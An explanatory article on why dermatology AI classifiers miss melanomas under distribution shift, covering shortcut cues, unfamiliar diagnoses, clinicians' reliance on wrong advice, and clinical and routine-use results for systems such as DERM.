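According to the ink study, the classifier failed because its training images showed ink more often beside melanomas than beside nevi. This is plausible, because doctors mark the lesions they plan to remove. But the training images are proprietary, so nobody outside the company can check.

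Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei showed that such an imbalance is enough to produce the effect. They took 35,574 public contest images, removed the images of benign lesions that contained ink, and added altered copies of the malignant ones that did. They then tested a network trained on this set on the lesions from the ink study, and did a similar experiment with rulers. Because they adjusted the number of copies to match the bias in the earlier studies, their result confirms the mechanism but does not show how strong it is in ordinary training data.

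Pen marks do not always make a network more likely to diagnose melanoma. In the 2019 contest, the 25 best algorithms recognised 53% of melanomas in pictures with pen marks and 71% in pictures without them. They labelled 23% of the marked melanomas as nevi, compared with 13% of the unmarked ones. The two groups contained different lesions, so the marked melanomas may have been harder to recognise. Still, which diagnosis a shortcut favours depends on the training images. A network trained on images from clinics where doctors mark mostly harmless moles could learn to classify marked lesions as harmless.

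Coloured stickers could make a classifier miss melanomas, which is more dangerous than the unnecessary alarms that ink and scale bars mostly caused. Some public pictures of benign nevi show a bright round sticker beside the lesion. If melanomas rarely appear with one, a network can learn the sticker as a sign of a harmless lesion and give a low score to any melanoma photographed next to it.

### Lesions that look unlike their diagnosis

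A network can also fail without any shortcut, because some lesions look unlike most others with the same diagnosis. Melanomas without pigment are the most important example. Because HAM10000 leaves them out, the contest algorithms had to learn them mainly from Barcelona's images. The algorithms recognised fewer of these melanomas than of the pigmented ones, and their wrong labels were different too:

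| Label given by the 25 best algorithms | Pigmented melanomas | Melanomas without pigment |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 71% | 46% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 2% | 27% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 1% | 5% |
| Nevus | 15% | 1% |
| Another label | 11% | 22% |

If a label of any of the three cancers counts as a detection, the algorithms detected about 78% of the melanomas without pigment and 74% of the pigmented ones. In triage, where any cancer label sends the patient to a dermatologist, the lack of pigment would have made little difference to sensitivity. A patient whose melanoma was mislabeled as basal cell carcinoma might have to wait longer, though, because doctors treat the two cancers within different time frames, as Tschandl and colleagues note.

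The lack of pigment did increase false alarms. The algorithms labelled 34% of nevi without pigment as cancer, compared with 11% of pigmented nevi.

Other unusual features had similar effects. The algorithms recognised 35% of nevi with a crust, compared with 82% of those without. They also recognised only 34% of nevi on the head and neck, compared with 84% of those on the torso. Combalia and colleagues suggest that long-term sun damage changes how lesions on the head and neck look through a dermatoscope. Hair across the lesion made little difference, except for actinic keratoses.

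These features can lower accuracy at a new clinic even if the camera is the same. If the clinic sees more older patients with sun-damaged faces, more of the nevi it photographs will look different from those in the training images.

### Diagnoses that were not in the training images

The diagnoses missing from the contest's training set were mostly scars and inflammation. *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, a June 2026 paper, reports that 2,047 test images, about a quarter of the test set, had one of these missing diagnoses.

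The 25 best algorithms labelled 47.1% of these lesions as cancer: 32.4% as basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% as melanoma and 6.9% as squamous cell carcinoma. Most of the lesions were benign, so a clinic that followed the labels would have biopsied hundreds of people unnecessarily.

The mistakes resulted from how the conditions looked. Scars are usually pink, like basal cell carcinomas, and the algorithms labelled 44% of scars as this cancer. They gave the same label to 36% of images of inflammatory disease. They more often mistook normal variations in skin colour, which include dark patches, for melanoma (31%).

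A diagnosis missing from the training data is an extreme case of changing frequency, since it rises from zero. When a known diagnosis becomes more common, a developer can correct for this by adjusting the network's scores, but the network has no score for a diagnosis it was never trained on. In the simplest design, it divides 100% among the diagnoses it was trained on, so a network trained without scars must label a scar as one of those diagnoses.

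The contest allowed the answer "none of these". On average, the 25 best algorithms gave that answer for 11% of the unfamiliar lesions, about the rate expected from guessing at random among nine answers. The winning algorithm gave it for only 1.6%, although its developers had trained it on extra pictures of healthy skin, warts and cysts. Dermatologists gave it for 26%, so these lesions were hard for people too.

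### Is the mix of conditions or the picture to blame?

Rikhye, Loh and colleagues at Google and Stanford estimated how much of a classifier's loss of accuracy comes from differences in the mix of skin conditions (*Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, 2025). Their network chose among 419 conditions using up to six clinical photographs, rather than dermoscopic images, and the answers to 25 questions about the patient. They tested it on cases from 22 clinics around San Francisco, some photographed by clinic staff and others by patients. They counted an answer as correct if the diagnosis preferred by a panel of dermatologists was among the network's top three.

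The Stanford cases included more skin infections than the development data, but fewer nevi and less eczema, acne and psoriasis. To measure the effect of this difference, Rikhye and colleagues drew a sample of the Stanford cases with the same mix of conditions as the development data, and a sample of the development cases with Stanford's mix.

| Test cases | Accuracy with their own mix | Accuracy with the other collection's mix |
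|---|---|---|
| Development data, held back for testing | 82.6% | 78.9% |
| Stanford, photographs by clinic staff | 73.6% | 83.6% |
| Stanford, photographs by patients | 70.7% | 79.1% |

Matching the mix of skin conditions removed the whole 9-point gap for photographs taken by staff and 8.4 of the 11.9 points for patients' photographs. A preprint of the study, *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2024), called differences in this mix the main source of errors, ahead of demographics and how the picture was taken.

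The reverse comparison gives a much smaller estimate. Matching the development cases to Stanford's mix lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, about two-fifths of the gap for staff photographs and a third for patients' photographs. The matched samples are also small. Rikhye and colleagues drew 500 patients' cases from only 569, so they could change the mix very little unless they used some cases more than once.

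The published version concludes only that the mix "contributed" to the lower accuracy, which is a weaker claim than the preprint's. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) still cites the study for the stronger claim that conditions matter more than image quality.

Of the image-quality problems that Rikhye and colleagues examined, only large areas of clothing or background were significantly linked to the network's errors. But the study's design made the effects of poor images hard to detect. Several photographs and a medical history can make up for one bad picture, and the researchers excluded cases that the panel could not diagnose, sometimes because the images were poor. The panel also worked from the same photographs as the network, so poor images may have hidden the same signs from both. The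 camera model was known for only about a tenth of the cases.

When all three panel members agreed on the diagnosis, the network was right for 82% of staff photographs and 72% of patients' photographs. The Stanford dermatologists were right for more than 90% of both. The reference diagnoses are most reliable in these cases, so the network's lower accuracy on patients' photographs suggests that they were harder for it, though the two groups also had different skin conditions.

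Evidence from other collections is mixed on whether accuracy falls because of the images themselves or the mix of conditions they show. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* reports that a network trained on cases from Hawaii and California had less difficulty with photographs from Colombia than with an Australian set made up mostly of high-risk conditions. The Colombian set had a mix of conditions similar to the training data. The earlier results on poor pictures from Denmark and on smartphones in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* suggest that the images themselves matter, although neither comparison held the lesions constant. The ink and scale-bar experiments did hold them constant, and changes to the picture alone caused large losses of specificity.

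The mix of conditions probably matters most for a network that must choose among hundreds of diseases. A classifier that only separates melanomas from nevi is less likely to encounter an unfamiliar disease, provided that doctors use it only on moles and possible melanomas. Its result depends more on whether a score is above or below one threshold, and a change in the picture can shift that score. Rikhye and colleagues' measure would often miss such a shift, because a melanoma that fell from first to third on the network's list would still count as correct.

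## How does a loss of accuracy become a missed melanoma?

A classifier misses a melanoma when it gives the lesion a score below the operating threshold. With a new camera or at a new clinic, many more melanomas can score below that threshold even while the usual measures of accuracy stay the same or improve. The patient's outcome then depends on who looks at the lesion next and how fast the melanoma grows.

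### An invented example with 10,000 lesions

Suppose a clinic photographs 10,000 lesions, 200 of them melanomas. The classifier's scores for benign lesions and for melanomas each follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. The mean score is 0 for benign lesions and 2 for melanomas. The classifier flags every lesion that scores above 0.355.

That threshold is 1.645 standard deviations below the melanomas' mean, so the classifier flags 95% of them. It is 0.355 above the benign lesions' mean, so the classifier clears about 64% of those. The difference between the scores of a random melanoma and a random benign lesion has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The melanoma scores higher whenever that difference is above zero, so:

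AUROC = Φ(2/√2) = 0.92

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

The clinic then buys a new camera that lowers every score by 0.6, and nobody changes the threshold. The last column of the table shows the opposite case, a camera that raises every score by 0.6.

| | Old camera | Scores fall by 0.6 | Scores rise by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas flagged | 190 | 170 | 198 |
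| Melanomas missed | 10 | 30 | 2 |
| Benign lesions flagged | 3,541 | 1,664 | 5,848 |
| Benign lesions cleared | 6,259 | 8,136 | 3,952 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 85% | 99% |
| Specificity | 64% | 83% | 40% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Overall accuracy | 64% | 83% | 41% |
| Share of cleared lesions that are benign | 99.84% | 99.64% | 99.94% |
| Share of flagged lesions that are melanomas | 5.1% | 9.3% | 3.3% |

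When the scores fall, the classifier misses three times as many melanomas, but AUROC stays at 0.92 because the order of the scores does not change.

The classifier misses 20 more melanomas, but its overall accuracy rises from 64% to 83% because it also correctly clears 1,877 more benign lesions. Accuracy counts every lesion equally, and 98% of the lesions are benign.

The negative predictive value, the share of cleared lesions that are benign, falls only from 99.84% to 99.64%. It would be 98% even if the program cleared every lesion, so it can't fall much. But the risk that a cleared lesion is a melanoma more than doubles, from 1 in 627 to 1 in 276.

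Dermatologists might welcome the new camera, because they would see 1,834 flagged lesions instead of 3,731, and a larger share would be melanomas. The drop in referrals is a warning sign, but a clinic would notice it only if it monitored its referral numbers.

Real shifts rarely move every score by the same amount. Han and colleagues' Reddit photographs came close to such a uniform shift, as poor pictures lowered sensitivity without significantly changing AUROC.

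### When the scores rise instead

If a camera instead raises every score by 0.6, the classifier finds about 8 more melanomas but flags 2,307 more benign lesions, or about 300 for each extra melanoma. If dermatologists biopsied one in five of those benign lesions, a share chosen only for illustration, they would do about 460 unnecessary biopsies. İsmail Mendi and colleagues list the drawbacks of a biopsy as scarring, clinic time and cost. The extra referrals could also lengthen the wait for patients who have cancer.

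The ink and scale-bar experiments produced false alarms. These are safer for a patient with melanoma than a missed diagnosis, so developers often deliberately set a low threshold. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* analysed 1,230 lesions that specialists saw after an AI assessment. The software's sensitivity was high, but its diagnosis matched the pathologist's in only 28.6% of cases. One likely reason is that such software may label a lesion melanoma when it estimates the chance at only 5%. According to the article, this cautious approach risks overdiagnosis and overtreatment. A shift that raised the scores further would add to the false alarms the clinic had already accepted.

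### What happens after a miss

A classifier used as a second opinion can change a clinician's decision. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) asked 11 doctors in Vienna to reassess suspicious lesions from their own recent patients, without telling them they had seen the lesions before. After seeing a network's probabilities, the doctors switched from removal to monitoring for 7 of 45 benign lesions, with no matching increase in errors on malignant ones.

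Hospitals hope that a low classifier score will let doctors leave a lesion in place and spare the patient surgery. But if the score is wrong, the doctor may leave a melanoma in place. Monitoring at least brings the patient back, so the doctor has another chance to catch a melanoma that changes between visits.

NICE's assessors estimated that a second read in triage would catch about three of every five cancers the software missed, which would reduce the 30 missed melanomas in the example to 12. The figure of 12 is probably optimistic, because the estimate covers all skin cancers and assumes that a "benign" label does not influence the reviewer. Without a second read, all 30 patients would leave the urgent pathway.

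A patient with several lesions has more chances of being referred, because the classifier needs to flag only one of them. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues ran their network on 1,521 dermoscopic pictures that 93 high-risk patients took of their own skin. It flagged only 58.7% of the pictures of malignant lesions, but 81.1% of the malignant lesions and 95.2% of the patients who had one. None of the lesions was a melanoma. Most of the malignant ones were actinic keratoses or very early cancers of the outer skin, which often occur in groups. A patient with melanoma usually has just one, so if the network misses it, another lesion is less likely to trigger a referral.

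A user who gets a false all-clear from a consumer app may cancel or put off seeing a doctor, and the company may never learn that the lesion was a melanoma.

### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

*Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a systematic review, suggests that clinicians and algorithms working together could overcome the limitations of both, including the algorithms' sensitivity to distribution shift. This requires clinicians to notice when the algorithm is wrong.

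Good advice does help clinicians. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, 41 clinicians raised their accuracy for melanoma from 69% to 83% with a network's support. Over all seven diagnoses, they reached 80% with its help, while the network alone reached 81%. Since they were only about as accurate as the network, they would be a poor safeguard if it got worse.

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues tested what happens when a classifier's advice is wrong. In their main experiment, 302 people from 41 countries, over half of them dermatologists, diagnosed dermoscopic images before and after seeing a neural network's probabilities. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. In a later round with 155 participants, they altered the probabilities for some images so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest probability. The median participant gained 9.5 percentage points from the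 genuine advice but lost 6.3 from the faulty advice. The faulty advice affected participants at every level of experience, including doctors with more than ten years of dermoscopy.

When the network disagreed with them in the main experiment, experts still changed their diagnosis 30% of the time even if they were sure of it, compared with 54% if they were unsure. Participants were also more likely to switch when the network scored its own answer far above theirs. This is a problem after a shift because, as Young and colleagues found, a network can be just as confident on unfamiliar lesions.

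The faulty advice in that experiment could be any wrong diagnosis, so the results don't show how often doctors accept a false all-clear. Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*. They asked 50 British family doctors to assess ten lesions before and after seeing advice from a fictitious AI system. The advice was wrong for two lesions, labelling a benign one malignant and a malignant one benign. For these two, correct diagnoses fell from 46% to 22% and correct management plans from 54% to 25%. The decline was significant for the malignant lesion as well as the benign one.

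Doctors who regularly used a dermatoscope resisted the wrong advice better, but 70% of the group had not used one in the past year. The experiment was small, and the participants knew their mistakes would not harm any patients. Some of the researchers worked for Skin Analytics.

Specialists seem harder to mislead. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 lesions as benign or malignant. When the dermatologists were right and the AI's advice was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). But they were even more reluctant to accept correct advice, changing a wrong answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%), so the system improved their overall accuracy by one percentage point.

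Liu (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* and found that, on the five lesions with wrong advice, the dermatologists' accuracy fell from 51.0% before the advice to 43.9% after it. Nearly half of their initial answers were therefore already wrong, and the system's advice then matched those mistakes. These matches may matter as much as the correct answers they gave up, because a doctor who already thinks a melanoma is a mole loses a reason to look again when the system labels it "benign".

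Interviews suggest that many clinicians would use such a tool this way. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, many saw AI as a "validator" for a decision they had already made.

A classifier that has worked well for months may be especially misleading after a change, because its users have learned to trust it. Liu also reanalysed a chess experiment in which the quality of the AI's advice dropped from 80% to 20% after 20 of the 30 decisions. With the advice, participants chose a good move about 70% of the time in the ten decisions before the drop, 21% in the next five and 33% in the last five, although their unaided choices had not clearly changed. Dermatologists might adapt more slowly than the chess players, because they rarely learn the true diagnosis of a lesion they did not biopsy.

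The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with simulated AI suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, again to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A good classifier would normally be wrong less often than these suggestions were.

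Explanations may not solve the problem. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 study of 76 dermatologists, balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with an AI system that explained its answers than with one that did not. But apparent support can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians written questions and answers from a chatbot-like system that cited its sources. When the system was wrong and the physicians had been right, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported the system, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did.

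Those questions involved no images. The physicians themselves also judged the citations, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may simply have been more plausible.

Withholding doubtful predictions also has a drawback. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment outside dermatology in which clinicians made better treatment decisions when the AI's wrong predictions were hidden than when they were shown. But the clinicians also became more likely to undertreat patients who needed help. If the same happened with skin lesions, clinicians might take a missing result as mild reassurance that a lesion is harmless.

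The commentary *Man, Machine, or Both* points out that experiments like these, unlike clinical practice, use lesions that someone has already selected, cropped and diagnosed. A doctor in a clinic can also touch the lesion, ask about its history and compare it with the patient's other moles, any of which might reveal that the classifier's score is wrong.

### AI assistance on light and dark skin

Even a classifier that is equally accurate on every skin tone can widen a gap between patients. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (2024), Groh, Badri and colleagues tested 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians on 364 ordinary photographs. Most of the photographs showed rashes and other conditions that look like inflammation, so the results apply only indirectly to melanoma.

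Each physician listed up to three diagnoses, then saw a network's suggestion. Without help, dermatologists listed the right diagnosis for 38% of their images, and primary-care physicians for 19% of theirs. Physicians' accuracy was about four percentage points lower on dark skin (types V and VI) than on lighter skin. The network was right 47% of the time, with similar accuracy across skin types.

On the eight main diseases, the classifier's suggestions raised the accuracy of dermatologists' leading diagnosis from 27% to 36% and that of primary-care physicians from 13% to 22%. But the suggestions helped primary-care physicians more on light skin than on dark skin, which widened the gap in their accuracy by five percentage points. The gap did not grow significantly for dermatologists. Groh and colleagues suggest that primary-care physicians know less about which diseases they can rule out on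 dark skin, so they find it harder to judge a suggestion.

One of the eight diseases was cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer that can look like eczema. With the network's help, dermatologists recognised 26% of the cases instead of 18%, and their specificity barely fell. Both groups of physicians were less likely to say they would send these patients for a biopsy when the skin was dark. If a classifier wrongly clears a lesion on dark skin, the doctor who sees the result might therefore already be less inclined to investigate.

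In this experiment, wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of the leading diagnosis by 1.2 percentage points in both groups, which was not statistically significant. The design probably limited the harm, because Groh and colleagues warned the physicians that the network was imperfect, showed them the right answer after every image, and let them add a suggestion to their list without giving up their own diagnosis.

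The physicians also had few correct answers to begin with. If they were right about as often on these images as on the others, a drop of 1.2 points would mean that the dermatologists lost roughly 4% of their correct answers and the primary-care physicians roughly 9%. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study lost 14%, and the family doctors in Micocci and colleagues' study lost about half.

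### What a delay costs

Breslow thickness is the main measure of how far an early melanoma has progressed. Pathologists measure it in millimetres under the microscope, from the granular layer near the surface of the skin (or the base of an ulcer) to the deepest melanoma cell. Thicker tumours are more likely to have spread.

Doctors assign a stage based on the melanoma's thickness, ulceration and spread. Stage I and II melanomas are confined to the original site, stage III melanomas have reached nearby skin or lymph nodes, and stage IV melanomas have spread further. In the data used to develop the eighth edition of the American Joint Committee on Cancer's staging system, 98% of patients with stage I melanoma survived the disease for at least five years, as did 90% with stage II and 77% with stage III. Survival within stage III ranged from 93% to 32%. Many of these patients were treated before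 modern drugs became available, so survival in the later stages may be better now.

İsmail Mendi and colleagues state that early diagnosis is highly effective in reducing deaths. Patients diagnosed at an early stage survive longer, which is consistent with this but does not show how many deaths earlier diagnosis prevents. If doctors find a melanoma two years sooner and the patient still dies on the same day, survival after diagnosis is two years longer even though the patient lived no longer. Slow-growing melanomas also spend more time at an early stage, so doctors are more likely to find them at that stage.

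Many studies that asked patients how long they had waited before seeing a doctor found little or no link between the wait and the thickness of the melanoma. One reason is that fast-growing tumours alarm people sooner. Suppose one melanoma grows 0.5 millimetres deeper each month and the patient sees a doctor after four months, while another grows 0.1 millimetres a month and the patient waits ten months. The first is then 2 millimetres thick and the second 1 millimetre, so the shorter delay goes with the thicker tumour.

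Waiting can still do harm. If a false all-clear delayed diagnosis by six months, a melanoma growing 0.5 millimetres thicker each month would be 3 millimetres thicker when found, and one growing 0.1 millimetres a month would be 0.6 millimetres thicker. These growth rates are invented, and real tumours do not grow so steadily, but they show why the average effect of delay is a poor guide to its effect on a particular patient.

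American registry studies have linked long waits between biopsy and surgery with higher mortality in early melanoma. Those waits begin after diagnosis, when the biopsy may already have removed much of the tumour. People who wait longer may also be frailer or have worse access to care. Randomly delaying patients' diagnoses to test the effect of delay would be unethical.

### Why survival differs by race

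In American registries, about 70% of Black patients with melanoma survive for five years, compared with more than 90% of white patients. Registries record race, not skin colour, so these figures are only a rough guide to how skin colour affects survival.

Later diagnosis explains part of the survival gap, since Black patients more often have thick or advanced tumours when doctors find them. Patients and doctors may be slower to suspect melanoma on dark skin, or poorer insurance and fewer dermatologists may delay the biopsy. Acral melanoma, which makes up a larger share of cases in Black patients, is easy to overlook on the sole of the foot and may behave more aggressively. Differences in treatment could also contribute. Comparing patients at the same stage narrows the gap but often does not remove it, so late diagnosis is unlikely to be the only cause.

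These differences arose without classifiers. A classifier with lower sensitivity on dark skin or on palms and soles would further delay diagnosis for patients who already tend to get one late. An accurate classifier could shorten those delays if it accepts lesions on palms and soles.

### Melanomas that would never have caused harm

Some melanomas grow so slowly that the patient would have died of something else before noticing any symptoms. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis. It differs from a false alarm because the pathologist does see melanoma under the microscope. The patient gets surgery, a scar and years of check-ups but doesn't live any longer.

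American doctors now diagnose several times as many melanomas per person as they did in the 1970s, while the death rate has changed much less. Better treatment and a real increase in the disease could explain some of this difference, but more skin checks and biopsies probably explain much of it. The re-reading of old specimens at Massachusetts General Hospital showed that pathologists' standards have changed too.

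Overdiagnosis is visible only in statistics. Doctors remove nearly every melanoma they find, so they can't learn which ones would have stayed harmless.

The 20 extra missed melanomas in the invented example therefore don't translate into a known number of deaths. Some would never have harmed the patient, some would still be curable when a doctor found them, and a few might spread in the meantime. The benefit of finding 8 extra melanomas when the scores rose is just as hard to estimate. Classifiers don't necessarily miss mainly the harmless ones, since the Danish networks misclassified melanomas regardless of how deep they had grown.

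## What do trials, health services and consumer apps show?

In clinical trials, classifiers have on average recognised melanomas about as often as dermatologists, but detection rates for individual systems range from 16% to 100%. DERM, the system with the most data from routine use, flags about 97% of melanomas, according to its maker. Consumer apps are much less reliable.

### Eleven studies in clinics

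A prospective study collects images from patients as they come to a clinic, instead of taking them from an archive. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 such studies of dermoscopic images, with more than 2,500 patients in total.

| | Sensitivity for melanoma (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
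|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80.9% (63.6% to 94.5%) | 75.6% (64.5% to 85.6%) |
| Dermatologists alone | 78.6% (67.5% to 88.1%) | 75.2% (63.3% to 84.3%) |

These averages come mostly from different studies with different patients. Only three studies tested software and dermatologists on the same lesions, and the dermatologists recognised more of the melanomas in all three. The software recognised 51%, 82% and 88% of melanomas, compared with 62%, 84% and 97% for the dermatologists, taking the better program where a study tested two. The software raised fewer false alarms in all three studies, but its advantage in the third is exaggerated because the researchers counted every recommendation to remove a lesion as a diagnosis of melanoma.

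A single poor result also lowers the AI average noticeably. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues averaged ten sets of AI results from five studies, giving each set equal weight. Four of the ten are for DERM. In the worst set, an algorithm recognised only 9 of 55 melanomas. Leaving that set out would raise the average sensitivity from 81% to 88%. The average excludes ADAE's results from the eight German hospitals because the researchers analysed those pictures retrospectively.

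One study also tested dermatologists working with AI. According to the counts in the article, they recognised all 38 melanomas and cleared 84% of the other lesions. The abstract gives their sensitivity as 91.9%, but that is their balanced accuracy.

### Why most of the studies had a high risk of bias

Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues assessed the 11 studies with QUADAS-2, a standard checklist for studies of diagnostic tests. Their main concern was lesion selection. Nine of the studies included only pigmented lesions or lesions that a doctor already suspected were melanoma.

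Nine studies also classified lesions only as melanoma or not melanoma, so a program that called a squamous cell carcinoma "not melanoma" would be scored as correct even though the patient had cancer. Another study scored results per patient instead of per lesion, so finding one melanoma counted as correct even if the doctor or program had misjudged the patient's other lesions.

Choosing lesions in advance lowers the measured specificity, as in the DERM+ study, and probably makes sensitivity look higher than it would be in screening. As an invented example, suppose 100 people have a melanoma and doctors suspect it in 80 of them. If a classifier flags 72 of those 80, a study of suspected lesions will report a sensitivity of 90%. If it flags only 10 of the 20 that the doctors overlooked, it catches 82 of the 100 melanomas, so its sensitivity in screening is 82%. A study that leaves out the overlooked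 melanomas can't measure this difference.

### A contest winner in the clinic

In *Comparison of humans versus mobile phone-powered artificial intelligence* (2023), Menzies, Sinz and colleagues tested two algorithms at two specialist centres, in Australia and Austria. The first had won the 2018 ISIC contest and outperformed experts in an online test with archive images, but at these centres it recognised 9 of 55 melanomas. The second was a newer algorithm of their own that chose among seven diagnoses. Both worked from phone pictures taken through a simple optical attachment.

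The main test covered 172 pigmented lesions that doctors were about to remove or biopsy. The table combines counts from the meta-analysis and from Matin and Dinnes's 2023 commentary, *Diagnosis of suspicious pigmented lesions in specialist settings with artificial intelligence*.

| | Melanomas recognised (of 55) | Other lesions wrongly called melanoma (of 117) | Correct diagnoses (of 172) |
|---|---|---|---|
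| Specialists | 34 | 17 | 125 (73%) |
| Newer algorithm | 28 | 7 | 127 (74%) |
| 2018 contest winner | 9 | 2 | 105 (61%) |
| Trainee doctors | 23 | 32 | 90 (52%) |

The contest winner still diagnosed more lesions correctly than the trainees, because it did well on the other diagnoses. The newer algorithm recognised six fewer melanomas than the specialists but matched their overall accuracy, because it recognised 64 of the 73 nevi, compared with their 54.

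The newer algorithm recognised three times as many melanomas as the contest winner in the same patients, so difficult lesions can't fully explain the contest winner's poor result. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues attribute the improvement to larger and more varied training data, but a comparison of two algorithms is weak evidence for that. The phone pictures may have lowered the contest winner's melanoma scores. It called only 11 of the 172 lesions melanoma, and the test used only the most probable diagnosis. A lower threshold for melanoma might have caught many of the missed cases, but with more false alarms.

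A second part of the trial was closer to screening. The researchers examined 5,696 pigmented lesions over the whole bodies of 66 high-risk patients and found 18 cancers. They compared decisions to dismiss, monitor or biopsy each lesion. The best version of the newer algorithm made the right decision 0.4 or 0.5 percentage points less often than the specialists, depending on how the researchers counted monitoring.

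Half a percentage point is about 28 lesions, more than the study's 18 cancers. A program that called every lesion harmless would have been right 99.7% of the time, so accuracy here mostly reflects how the algorithm handled harmless moles. The trial also had too few cancers to measure sensitivity precisely.

In a more recent study, *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot and colleagues, 2026), experienced doctors were also more accurate than AI models on complex and atypical lesions, according to Dermatology Times.

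### DERM in routine use

The largest set of results from routine use comes from Skin Analytics, the maker of DERM. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, a conference poster by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, covers 150,854 patients seen between December 2023 and November 2025. All of its authors work for the company.

DERM assessed 116,419 lesions, so at least 34,000 of the patients had no lesion assessed. It flagged 96.9% of 1,889 melanomas and missed about 59. It flagged 98.1% of invasive melanomas, which have grown beneath the outer layer of the skin.

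A dermatologist also reviewed every lesion, which is a good way to find cancers the software missed. But lesions judged benign did not need a biopsy, so a melanoma that both DERM and the dermatologist missed could count as a correct clearance. The analysis also leaves out 26,183 lesions (22%) with no final diagnosis.

In the poster, DERM's specificity depended heavily on the choice of lesions. It cleared 87.1% of the lesions that dermatologists judged benign without a biopsy, but only 23.7% of the benign lesions that they biopsied.

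In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, an NHS hospital team in north-west England reported a similar specificity for DERM, 21%. DERM's sensitivity for skin cancer was 95.3% in the biopsied lesions. The dermatologists' first diagnosis had a sensitivity of 88.5% and a specificity of 61%. As in the German study of ADAE, the dermatologists' figures measure their diagnoses, not their decisions to biopsy.

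Dermatologists found some cancers that DERM had missed. They reviewed 311 of its assessments and sent 80 patients to a clinic. Thirty-five had biopsies, which revealed three basal cell carcinomas and one squamous cell carcinoma among lesions that DERM had called benign. DERM also labelled an invasive melanoma as actinic keratosis. That patient still saw a dermatologist, but a hospital that gave actinic keratoses low priority might have delayed the appointment.

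A team in Birmingham tested DERM on 6,900 patients. It flagged all 59 melanomas, compared with 86% for a 2021 version, according to Medscape's *AI Can Flag Skin Cancer With Near-Perfect Accuracy* (2023). But the reviewing dermatologists could see DERM's answers, and may have been less likely to question its benign results.

### Discharge without a clinician

Missed cancers are harder to find when no clinician reviews the discharged patients. In the autonomous pathway at two hospital sites, the software checked that each picture was dermoscopic and of adequate quality before assessing the lesion. Of the patients offered this pathway, 86% agreed to let the software make the decision.

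After exclusions, DERM discharged 31% of patients at one site and 25% at the other, or about 2,100 to 2,600 of the 8,391 patients. HealthDay (2026) reports that false negatives were rare and that the researchers found no adverse outcomes "within available follow-up". It doesn't give the number of false negatives, how the researchers looked for them, or how long the follow-up lasted.

DERM will probably miss some cancers even if it works as well as its maker claims. McLauchlan and colleagues found that 99.9% of the lesions DERM cleared were not melanoma. At that rate, two or three of the discharged patients would have a melanoma. At the 99.96% quoted in Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust's *West Middlesex University Hospital launches autonomous AI technology*, about one would. If a shift tripled the number of missed melanomas, there might still be only three to eight, and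 slow-growing ones could take years to be noticed.

The pathway saved an estimated 2,851 hours of clinicians' time. Its biopsy rate was 26% to 29%, compared with 43% when dermatologists saw patients face to face. The lower biopsy rate may have little to do with letting the software act alone, because Skin Analytics' *Autonomous AI* page lists similar rates for ordinary remote assessment by dermatologists (27%) and for DERM with human review (26%).

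Lucy Thomas, who led the research, is on the company's clinical advisory board. A grant from La Roche-Posay, a skincare brand, paid for part of the study.

### DERM+ and DEXI

The DERM+ study gives more precise figures for melanoma because every lesion had a biopsy. Helen Marsden of Skin Analytics led the research, and HealthDay (2026) reported the results from an American dermatology congress. The researchers collected 1,074 lesion images taken with an iPhone 11 and one model of dermoscopic lens, and 992 passed the software's image checks.

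DERM+ flagged 93.7% of the 126 melanomas (95% interval about 88% to 97%), 99.2% of basal cell carcinomas and every squamous cell carcinoma, so melanoma was the cancer it missed most often. Its specificity was 24.4%, close to DERM's for biopsied lesions.

These results apply only to pictures that passed the checks, and to one combination of phone and lens. The checks rejected 8% of the pictures. In the north-west England study of DERM, 208 of 1,230 lesions (17%) had pictures unsuitable for analysis. Routine photography therefore seems to produce more unusable pictures than a planned study does, although the products and checks may differ. Rejecting a bad picture is safer than classifying the lesion from it, provided someone takes another or a clinician examines the lesion.

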